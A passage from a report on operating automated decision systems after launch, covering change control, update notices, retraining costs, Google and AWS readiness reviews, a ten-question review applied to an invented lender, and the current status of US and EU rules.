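2. Could it alter any decision, or what reviewers see? If so, it needs a retest, and a new approval if it fails.
3. If neither applies, a log entry is enough, with the date, the reason and the name of the person responsible.

Using the score in collections would need a new approval. A changed threshold or prompt, a retrained model, or a supplier's update would need a retest. Replacing a broken disk would need a log entry.

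The EU's AI Act makes similar distinctions for systems it classes as high-risk. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) summarises the Act as requiring a new assessment when a system's purpose changes or when an unplanned change affects its compliance. For systems that keep learning after launch, changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment do not require a new one. Whether a software library update requires a new assessment depends on its effects.

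For the retest, the lender can run last month's 10,000 applications through the old and new versions and compare the results case by case, because the totals can match even when individual decisions differ. Suppose each version approves 7,000 people, but the new one approves 400 whom the old one didn't and drops 400 whom the old one approved. The approval rate is unchanged, but 800 people get a different result. The senior analyst should read a sample of those 800 cases before release.

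This comparison doesn't help after a change in the law, because the two versions may agree and both be wrong. The lender instead needs test cases written from the new legal text, as in the Australian example.

Two rules make the sorting harder to evade. The person who wants to release a change shouldn't be the one who classifies it. The lender should compare each new version with both the approved version and the latest one. Otherwise, ten small threshold changes could each pass a retest but together double the number of risky loans.

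### Approving some changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe an early form of the scheme with two main parts: a list of the changes the manufacturer expects to make, and an account of how it will make and test them while keeping the device safe and effective. The manufacturer must also monitor performance in real use. The FDA's December 2024 guidance adds an assessment of the benefits and risks of the planned changes. A change that gives the device a new intended use generally stays outside the plan.

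The invented lender could borrow the idea for retraining:

| Part of the plan | What the committee approves in advance |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the default model every quarter, with the same inputs and type of model |
| Data | The latest 15 months of loans with known outcomes, with the newest three months kept for testing |
| Limits | Predicted defaults of at most 4.2% overall and 9% among self-employed borrowers, and different results for at most 8% of last month's applications |
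| Release | A tenth of applications for the first week, with the old version ready to restore |
| Notice | A half-page summary for reviewers before the release |

Suppose a retrained model's predicted default rates are 2.5% for salaried borrowers and 9.5% for the self-employed. With the usual mix of borrowers, the overall rate is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 9.5% = 3.9%, slightly better than the 4% the committee first approved. But the model breaks the limit for self-employed borrowers, so the data team can't release it under the plan. The committee may still accept it after looking at why that group's results got worse.

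This plan would not cover new inputs, a new type of loan, a different definition of default or a change in the law. The committee should also give the plan an expiry date, since limits that made sense when it approved them may be too loose or too strict two years later.

It is less clear how well such plans work in practice. Ferrario and Hatherley give no figures on how manufacturers have used them. When the FDA accepts a plan, it judges the method before there are results to assess. Assessing the results would require knowing how many updates manufacturers have released under their plans, how many candidate updates failed the manufacturers' own limits, and how patients fared afterwards.

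### What users can't know after an update

An update that passes every test can still cause trouble for the people who work with the system. Expert users may be unable to tell why the current version of a model answers a case differently from the previous one, a problem the philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls *update opacity*.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that people learn from experience when to trust a system. After an update, that experience may no longer apply. The information that users need may not exist, may be in a technical file they never see, or may be too detailed to absorb during a shift.

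In one hypothetical example, a hospital system advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them or keep watching. New software on the hospital's scanners changes the images, so the supplier retrains the model. Its overall accuracy improves slightly and it stays within its approved limits. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases change more often than before. Four days later, a doctor who hasn't heard about the update keeps an elderly patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The supplier can show that the system met its limits and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at launch, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

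Hatherley's earlier work suggests two remedies. Suppliers can keep reporting on a model throughout its life, or they can restrict updates so that the model's behaviour stays the same where users rely on it. The second remedy could preserve mistakes that users have come to rely on.

Ferrario and Hatherley add a rule for deciding which updates to announce, since staff would soon ignore a notice about every one. The organisation chooses a set of measures, m, such as accuracy and the results for particular groups. It records them at launch, t₀, and after each update, tᵢ. It tells users about an update when

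Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where Δ is the distance between the two sets of measures and ε is the largest change that users don't need to hear about. The simplest distance adds up the absolute differences. Suppose the invented lender's software normally sends 10% of applications to staff and suggests approving 60% of those. After an update, the figures are 11% and 52%. The distance is 1 + 8 = 9 points, so with ε set at 5, the lender should tell its reviewers.

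The notice should suit the reader. A reviewer needs a line on the screen, such as "The software now suggests refusal more often for applicants with irregular incomes." A manager needs a summary, and an auditor needs the full test record. Ferrario and Hatherley also want users or their organisations to confirm that they received the notice, so that investigators can later establish who knew about the change.

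The rule can miss a change that moves a system back towards its starting point. If the lender restores the original version after six months, the distance from launch is zero and the rule requires no notice, even though the reviewers have spent those months getting used to something else. The lender can fix this by also measuring the distance from the version people used last week. Choosing the measures is harder. In the stroke example, overall accuracy barely changes, so the rule would work only if somebody had thought to track elderly patients separately. Ferrario and Hatherley haven't tested the rule with users, and they leave comparing different kinds of notice to later research.

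### How often to retrain

Without retraining, drift can make a model badly wrong, as it did with the hospital admissions model. But frequent retraining means more releases, and each one can introduce a new fault, requires tests and approval, and makes reviewers' experience with earlier versions a little less useful.

A repair can also cause a fault in ordinary software, without any retraining, as happened in the Australian system. According to DEWR, two defects had kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. The department released a fix in August 2023, but it introduced a new error. The system now failed to release people from the penalty zone after a demerit that had helped put them there was removed. This affected 73 people before staff found the error in February 2024. The repair was still worth making, since the original defects had gone on for years, but it needed a test for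 what happens when a demerit is removed.

A rough calculation can help the invented lender choose how often to retrain. Suppose the default rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each month since the last retraining, which adds seven bad loans a month at $2,000 each. Each retraining costs $20,000 in testing and approval. It also has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that causes 140 bad loans a month for four months, at an expected cost of 2% × 560 × $2,000 = $22,400. The last column repeats the calculation for drift one-fifth as fast.

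| Retraining | Yearly cost of releases | Yearly cost of drift | Total | Total with slower drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $508,800 | $0 | $508,800 | $508,800 |
| Quarterly | $169,600 | $168,000 | $337,600 | $203,200 |
| Twice a year | $84,800 | $420,000 | $504,800 | $168,800 |
| Yearly | $42,400 | $924,000 | $966,400 | $227,200 |

Quarterly retraining is cheapest with the faster drift, and twice a year is cheapest with the slower drift. An advance plan would make each approval cheaper. But even if testing and approval were free, quarterly retraining would still cost slightly less than monthly with the faster drift, at $257,600 a year against $268,800, because each retraining risks introducing new faults. These results depend heavily on the invented 2%, which a lender could replace with the rate from its own record of faulty releases.

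The calculation also assumes that retraining removes the drift, which is too optimistic for a lender that waits 12 months for labels. If rents rise suddenly in January, no loan made after the rise will have a known outcome until the following January, so monthly retraining until then would teach the model nothing about the higher rents. If the model is trained on the latest 12 months of labelled loans, only half of them will reflect the new rents 18 months after the rise, and all of them after two years. When early arrears show that defaults are rising, the lender can lower its approval threshold straight away, after a quick retest, and retrain the model as the labels arrive.

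## Reviewing readiness before launch and during operation

The hypothetical lender now tests each change to its system, but nobody has checked whether the system's owner, alarms, stop mechanism and fallback would work together. A *readiness review* is a structured check, before launch or during operation, that an organisation can run a system safely. Google and Amazon both review their online services this way and have published their procedures.

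### How Google takes over a service

At Google, the developers who build a service can ask a separate team of *site reliability engineers* to run it. That team reviews the service before it accepts responsibility. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the steps:

1. **Engagement.** One to three engineers from the operations team meet the developers. They agree on a measurable target for reliability and a timetable.
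2. **Analysis.** The engineers study the design, read reports on recent incidents and work through a checklist written for that service. They might ask whether an update reaches too much of the system at once, or whether every failure that users see sets off an alert.
3. **Improvement.** The two teams rank the problems, negotiate a plan and fix them together. The length of this step varies most.
4. **Training.** The reviewers teach the rest of the operations team, partly through hands-on exercises.
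5. **Handover.** The developers transfer responsibility in stages and stay available to give advice.
6. **Continuous improvement.** The operations team reviews new changes and suggests repairs as it learns from incidents.

The reviewers have a strong reason to be thorough because their own team will have to deal with any fault they miss. Members of a credit committee, by contrast, can approve a lending system and have no further involvement with it.

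This kind of review usually covers a service that has already launched. Google considers this the review's main limitation, because design faults take a lot of work to fix by then. The company therefore began to involve operations engineers in some services from the design stage.

According to Google's *SRE Engagement Model*, the operations team may also hand back a service that runs well without help, has become less important or is near the end of its life. In one case, the operations engineers for Google's anti-abuse tools wanted to analyse each change in depth, while the developers needed to respond to attacks quickly. Over several years, the developers formed their own infrastructure team and learned to run the tools themselves. The operations engineers then withdrew from direct support, and Google reports no loss of reliability.

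The other case went less smoothly. Developers began to replace a data pipeline that Google's revenue depended on while an operations team kept the old one running, and communication between the two groups broke down. Google eventually disbanded two operations teams and put the developers in charge of both pipelines, which it expected to overlap for 18 to 24 months.

In both cases the service kept running after the handback. That may be reasonable for a data pipeline, since the developers know it well. But it must be possible to keep a lending system switched off after a failed review, or applicants will get decisions from software that the reviewers thought unfit.

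### How Amazon turns incidents into questions

After any significant incident, even one that customers didn't notice, a team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) analyses the cause and works out how to prevent a repeat. This protects only the service where the incident happened, so AWS created its operational readiness review to pass the lesson on to every other team.

AWS's *The ORR tool* recommends drawing questions from past incidents, near misses and failures that people fear but haven't yet seen. One example question is whether any of the team's servers accept only a single security certificate and so lose their connection when someone replaces it. "Yes" counts as a high risk, and the guidance beside the question explains a safer method. The invented lender could base a question on its mix-up of monthly and annual income, asking every team that buys data who would notice by the next morning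 if a supplier changed the meaning of a field.

Teams start answering the readiness questions while they design a service, continue during development and testing, and finish with a plan for the remaining risks. They then review the full service at least once a year, according to AWS's *Gaining adoption*. Separate checklists cover new services, major features, minor features and the annual review.

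Teams assess themselves and could easily give generous answers, so an experienced engineer called an "Ops Champion" challenges each team's answers. AWS's *Iteration* explains that these engineers also read new incident reports and update the questions.

Several of the sample questions in AWS's *Appendix B* are about practice, such as whether the team has rehearsed a restart or staged a failure to see if the alarms work and the on-call engineers can find the cause. The team should also run a large load test on the live system before launch and every quarter afterwards.

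### What both procedures leave out

Neither procedure checks whether a system's decisions are right. Google's review covers architecture, monitoring, emergencies, capacity, changes and performance, where performance means availability, speed and efficiency. Amazon's sample questions cover similar topics. A lending system could therefore pass both reviews while wrongly refusing people every day.

The procedures also suit faults that appear quickly. When a website stops responding, its operators usually know within minutes and can confirm a repair the same day. But a lender has to plan for a year without labels showing whether borrowers repaid, and for never getting labels for the applicants it refused.

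Both companies also treat a stopped service as the failure to avoid. Amazon's samples include questions about how fast a team can restart a service, but not about who may switch it off because it is harming people, or who will make the decisions in the meantime. That focus suits procedures designed for reliability, but a lender that copied them unchanged would review the risk of outages thoroughly and miss the risk of harmful decisions.

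### Ten questions and the evidence for each

A review for a decision system can follow Amazon's practice of asking for a practical demonstration, since documents alone are weak evidence. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* describes monitoring reports at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, that showed one employee handling as many as 603 live chats at once, although the system allowed only three. A reviewer could have missed this discrepancy by checking only that the reports existed, rather than asking somebody to explain the highest number.

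The table scores the fictional lender on ten questions at the time its committee signed the launch file, before it had filled any of the roles. A partial answer counts as a fail.

| Question | Evidence that counts as a pass | The lender at launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the live system match the approved one? | Someone compares the live version and thresholds with the file on launch day | Same model and thresholds | Pass |
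| 2. Did the tests cover current applicants and staff? | Results of a silent run on recent applications and a pilot with real reviewers | Old loans and made-up applications | Fail |
| 3. Who answers for outcomes? | A signed acceptance naming the owner, the deputy and their powers | Three candidates, no name | Fail |
| 4. Who checks the decisions? | Hours in that person's schedule, and a first sample already read | Nobody | Fail |
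| 5. What is normal, and what early signs replace late labels? | A baseline for each group, and an arrears report run on past loans | A predicted 4%, no early signs | Fail |
| 6. Do alarms reach someone who acts? | A log of a planted fault and the time of the response | A dashboard of uptime and volume | Fail |
| 7. Who can stop the system? | A dated rehearsal in which that person stopped it | An engineer with no instructions | Fail |
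| 8. Who decides cases while it is stopped? | Names of trained staff, and a day on which they did the work | Staff for a tenth of applications | Fail |
| 9. Who hears about new laws and changes at suppliers? | A test notice that reached the owner | No owner to tell | Fail |
| 10. Can the lender correct wrong decisions? | One appeal followed to a new decision, and a list of everyone a made-up fault would affect | Appeals work, but nobody has tried to make the list | Fail |

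The lender had passed every test in its launch file, and it fails nine of these ten questions.

A written plan isn't enough, because the stop rehearsal can reveal gaps that the plan doesn't show. Suppose a reviewer phones the head of risk at 11:00 on a Tuesday and reports a made-up fault in the income data. The head of risk takes 20 minutes to decide, then can't reach the lead engineer, who is on a train. The deputy stops the software at 11:50, but three loans approved earlier still go out because the payment system runs from its own queue. About 12 applicants wait an hour longer than usual. The lender learns that it needs a second phone number and a way to hold payments.

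The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other US banking regulators, recommends "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the model changed. At the invented lender, an internal auditor could lead the review with help from an engineer outside the project. The head of lending shouldn't lead it, because the review examines their own work.

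### Delay, limited launch or refusal

Some of the nine failures are more urgent than others. A fault in the income data could do harm on the first day, so before launch the lender needs an owner, a checker, working alarms, a rehearsed procedure for stopping the system, and a fallback. It should also find out by then whether it can list the people affected by a fault. The arrears report will have no live figures until month 4, so the lender could finish it after launch if someone has agreed to do it by a set date.

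Suppose the urgent work takes six weeks, and the lender plans to keep only two of the 20 reviewers who decided every application before the launch, at $5,000 a month each. Paying the other 18 during the delay costs 18 × $5,000 × 1.5 = $135,000. The misread incomes described earlier would cost $40,000 a day in bad loans. With nobody reading decisions, that fault might go unnoticed for a month, until the first missed payments, and cost $1.2 million. If the work would let the lender catch it almost at once, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of such a fault is above 135,000 / 1,200,000, or about 11%.

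The delay is also the best time to settle the fallback, because the lender still employs people who know how to decide loans. After 18 of them leave, it would have to hire and train replacements.

After the six weeks, the lender still won't know whether the software refuses the right people. A *limited launch* can help it find out. The software approves its usual 7,000 applications a month, but staff decide the 2,000 it would have declined, along with the 1,000 it already refers to them. This takes six reviewers instead of the planned two, which adds $20,000 a month. If staff approve 100 of the 2,000, the lender can learn why the software would have refused them, and in a year it will know whether they repaid.

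As with any restriction, the lender should write down in advance the conditions for ending the limited launch. For example, it might let the software decline applicants automatically once the first arrears figures are close to the expected 3% and staff are overturning fewer than 2% of the suggested refusals.

A reviewer is right to refuse a launch when more time wouldn't fix the failure. The lender shouldn't launch if everyone who controls the thresholds declines to take responsibility for the outcomes, if the law requires reasons that the software can't produce, or if harm would build up faster than anyone could stop it and the software has no automatic limit. Reviewers need the power to refuse because, if they can only recommend more work, they will eventually approve a system that should never run.

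### When to repeat the review

The answers in the table go out of date. The head of risk may change jobs, and a stop that worked in March may fail after a new payment system arrives in June. Each piece of evidence therefore needs an expiry date, such as one year after the stop rehearsal.

The invented lender could repeat the whole review in month 13, when the first labels arrive, and every year after that. Between full reviews, particular events would reopen particular questions:

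- When a named person leaves, the reviewer repeats the questions that depend on that person.
- After a serious fault, the reviewer repeats the questions about detection, stopping and correction, and adds a question that would have caught the fault.
- When a change needs a new approval, the reviewer goes through all ten.

In month 4, the auditor should also check that someone has read the first arrears report. A short visit is enough, and there is still time then to start the task if nobody has.

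### When to retire a system

A system's workload can become too small to justify its upkeep. Suppose applications for one of the lender's older products fall to 200 a month. Staff could decide them all in 50 hours a month, which is 40% of one reviewer's time and costs about $24,000 a year. If the software costs $75,000 a year to maintain, the lender should retire it and use staff, who are cheaper and can also explain their decisions. The lender should also retire a system if it can't find a new owner for it, if the system no longer complies with the law and can't be fixed, or if the system fails the same question in review after review.

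To retire a service, Google first closes it to new users and moves existing users to its replacement. The operations team supports both systems during the move, so it has to plan for enough staff. After the shutdown, engineers delete references to the old service from live settings and documents. Knight Capital did not complete this last step when it retired Power Peg.

Shutting down a lending system leaves more unfinished work than shutting down a website. When the invented lender switches its software off, 12 months of automatic loans still have no label, and recently refused applicants may still appeal. The outcome owner should stay in the role until the last labels arrive and the appeal period ends. The lender also has to keep the final version of the software and its records long enough to explain past decisions.

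### What the rules require after launch

Three sets of rules show how much the legal position varies:

| Rules | Who they cover | Expectations after launch | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking guidance SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Compare predictions with outcomes, monitor performance, respond to deterioration | Current since 17 April 2026, not enforceable in itself |
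| White House budget office memo M-25-21 | US federal agencies with high-impact AI | Monitor for harm, train staff, provide fail-safes and appeals | In force, deadline passed on 3 April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Companies that supply or use high-risk systems | Monitor, oversee, correct and report | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which had guided American banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve states that supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking.

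The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. If the invented lender were a large bank, the guidance would cover its default model, but not the language model that reads incomes from bank statements or a simple rule that blocks suspected fraud. All three can decide the same application, and the regulators expect a bank's general risk management to cover what the guidance omits, so the lender would do best to review the whole chain at once.

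SR 26-2 also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. This definition covers the wrongful refusal of an applicant only indirectly, for example through lost business or a lawsuit. Other laws protect applicants, but a bank could follow this guidance closely and still measure only its own losses.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between *providers*, who develop a system or put their name on it, and *deployers*, who use it. Providers of high-risk systems must collect data on performance throughout the system's life, correct faults and report serious incidents to the authorities. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If deployers find a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider. A lender that builds its own credit-scoring model has both sets of duties.

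None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists by purpose, including most credit scoring of individuals, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A European lender that launches a credit-scoring system now has about a year before it must meet these duties, though its applicants already need the protection they provide.

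### Unassessed risks at the US tax agency

The federal memo has been in force long enough for auditors to check the results. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, issued *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, Cohn (2026) reports that TIGTA found the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and in some cases hadn't yet assessed the risks.

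Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that auditors looked at the documents behind five IRS uses of AI. One had records of numerous testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation. IRS managers said they had checked whether the data was good enough, but had not made it a priority to document those checks or set standard procedures for them.

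The managers may well be right that staff did the checks, but without records, a reviewer can't tell a tested system from an untested one, and the next team can't repeat the test after a change. Four of the five cases would fail the second of the ten questions, though five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the agency.

The IRS agreed with the recommendations and told the auditors it had already acted on the one about data. It promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, about seven months after the federal deadline. Those systems were already making or shaping decisions before the assessments were finished.

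IRS rules provide for independent reviews of every high-impact use, continuing performance checks, and a power to overrule officials who decide that a use isn't high-impact after all. The rules also let pilot projects go ahead without some of the minimum safeguards if a senior official certifies the projects.

The IRS also had trouble keeping track of its systems. GAO counted 126 active uses of AI in the agency's inventory as of June 2025, of which 65 were exempt from public reporting or too sensitive for it. In a 2025 audit, TIGTA had also recommended using the results of tax examinations to monitor the models that sort and select returns. An examination shows whether a selected return contained an error, so the IRS already collects labels that many organisations would like to have. It still needs to examine some returns that the models did not select, just as a lender needs to learn about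 the people it declines.

Other agencies have similar gaps. The news site MeriTalk reports that auditors found the US Department of Agriculture had put introducing AI ahead of security controls.

### Objections to readiness reviews

Reviewers can check staffing, alarms and the means of stopping the system before launch, so organisations have good reason not to postpone these questions. The nuclear reviews described at the start of the report show how much can be checked in advance. But even a demanding launch review can only test the arrangements that exist on that day, so later reviews are still needed. Australia's welfare software could have passed a perfect review in March 2022 and begun making unlawful cancellations in April, when the law changed. Amazon's yearly repeat of its review is partly a check that nothing has changed since the last one.

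Engineers often complain that checklists produce paperwork, and the people who design them seem to agree. AWS leaves out medium and low risks so that the review doesn't overburden teams. Asking for a rehearsal instead of a plan helps, because a rehearsal can show that the plan doesn't work. The reviewer should choose the time without warning, since a rehearsal announced weeks ahead may only test how people respond when they are prepared for it. A reviewer can also drop questions that no longer fit the system. The IRS, by contrast, had too little paperwork, and four of its five teams would have been better off with a page of test results.

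The engineering time required is a more serious objection. Google found that taking on each service typically occupied two or three engineers for two or three quarters, which is 12 to 27 months of one person's time if they worked on nothing else. Few organisations could spend that on a tool that sorts incoming mail. Google gives services with modest needs written guides or a few hours of advice instead.

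The same approach works for decision systems. Answering the ten questions might take the invented lender 80 hours, or $6,000 at $75 an hour, which is the cost of three bad loans. For the spreadsheet that staff use to choose which late payers to call first, an hour is probably enough to ask who owns it, how they would notice an error and how to work without it. Similarly, the Federal Reserve says a bank may only need to list the models it considers immaterial and watch for conditions that would make them important. If the lender starts using the spreadsheet to decide who gets a payment holiday, the spreadsheet needs the full review. It is easy to forget to watch for such changes, so the short review should ask every year what people do with the results.

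### Do reviews reduce incidents?

There is little evidence on whether readiness reviews reduce incidents, even for ordinary online services. AWS's *The ORR mechanism* says the aim is fewer, shorter and smaller incidents, and another AWS page says the reviews help to achieve this, but neither page gives figures. Google describes what its engineers learned from years of reviews but doesn't compare incidents at reviewed and unreviewed services. Both companies have kept investing in their procedures, which suggests that people inside find them useful, but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the reviews rather than from having skilled engineers nearby.

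Comparing incident counts with and without reviews could mislead in either direction. Companies tend to review their most important services first, and those may have more incidents because more people use them. A good review also improves monitoring, so recorded incidents may rise afterwards even if the service is getting safer.

A company with more systems than reviewers could fairly test whether reviews prevent incidents by choosing the order of review at random. Suppose it has 100 systems, each with about one serious incident a year, and reviews 50 now and the other 50 after a year. If reviews prevent 30% of incidents, it should see about 35 incidents in the first group and 50 in the second during that year. That difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, too small to establish that reviews work. The company might learn more by planting the same harmless fault in test copies of all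 100 systems and measuring how long each team takes to notice and stop it.
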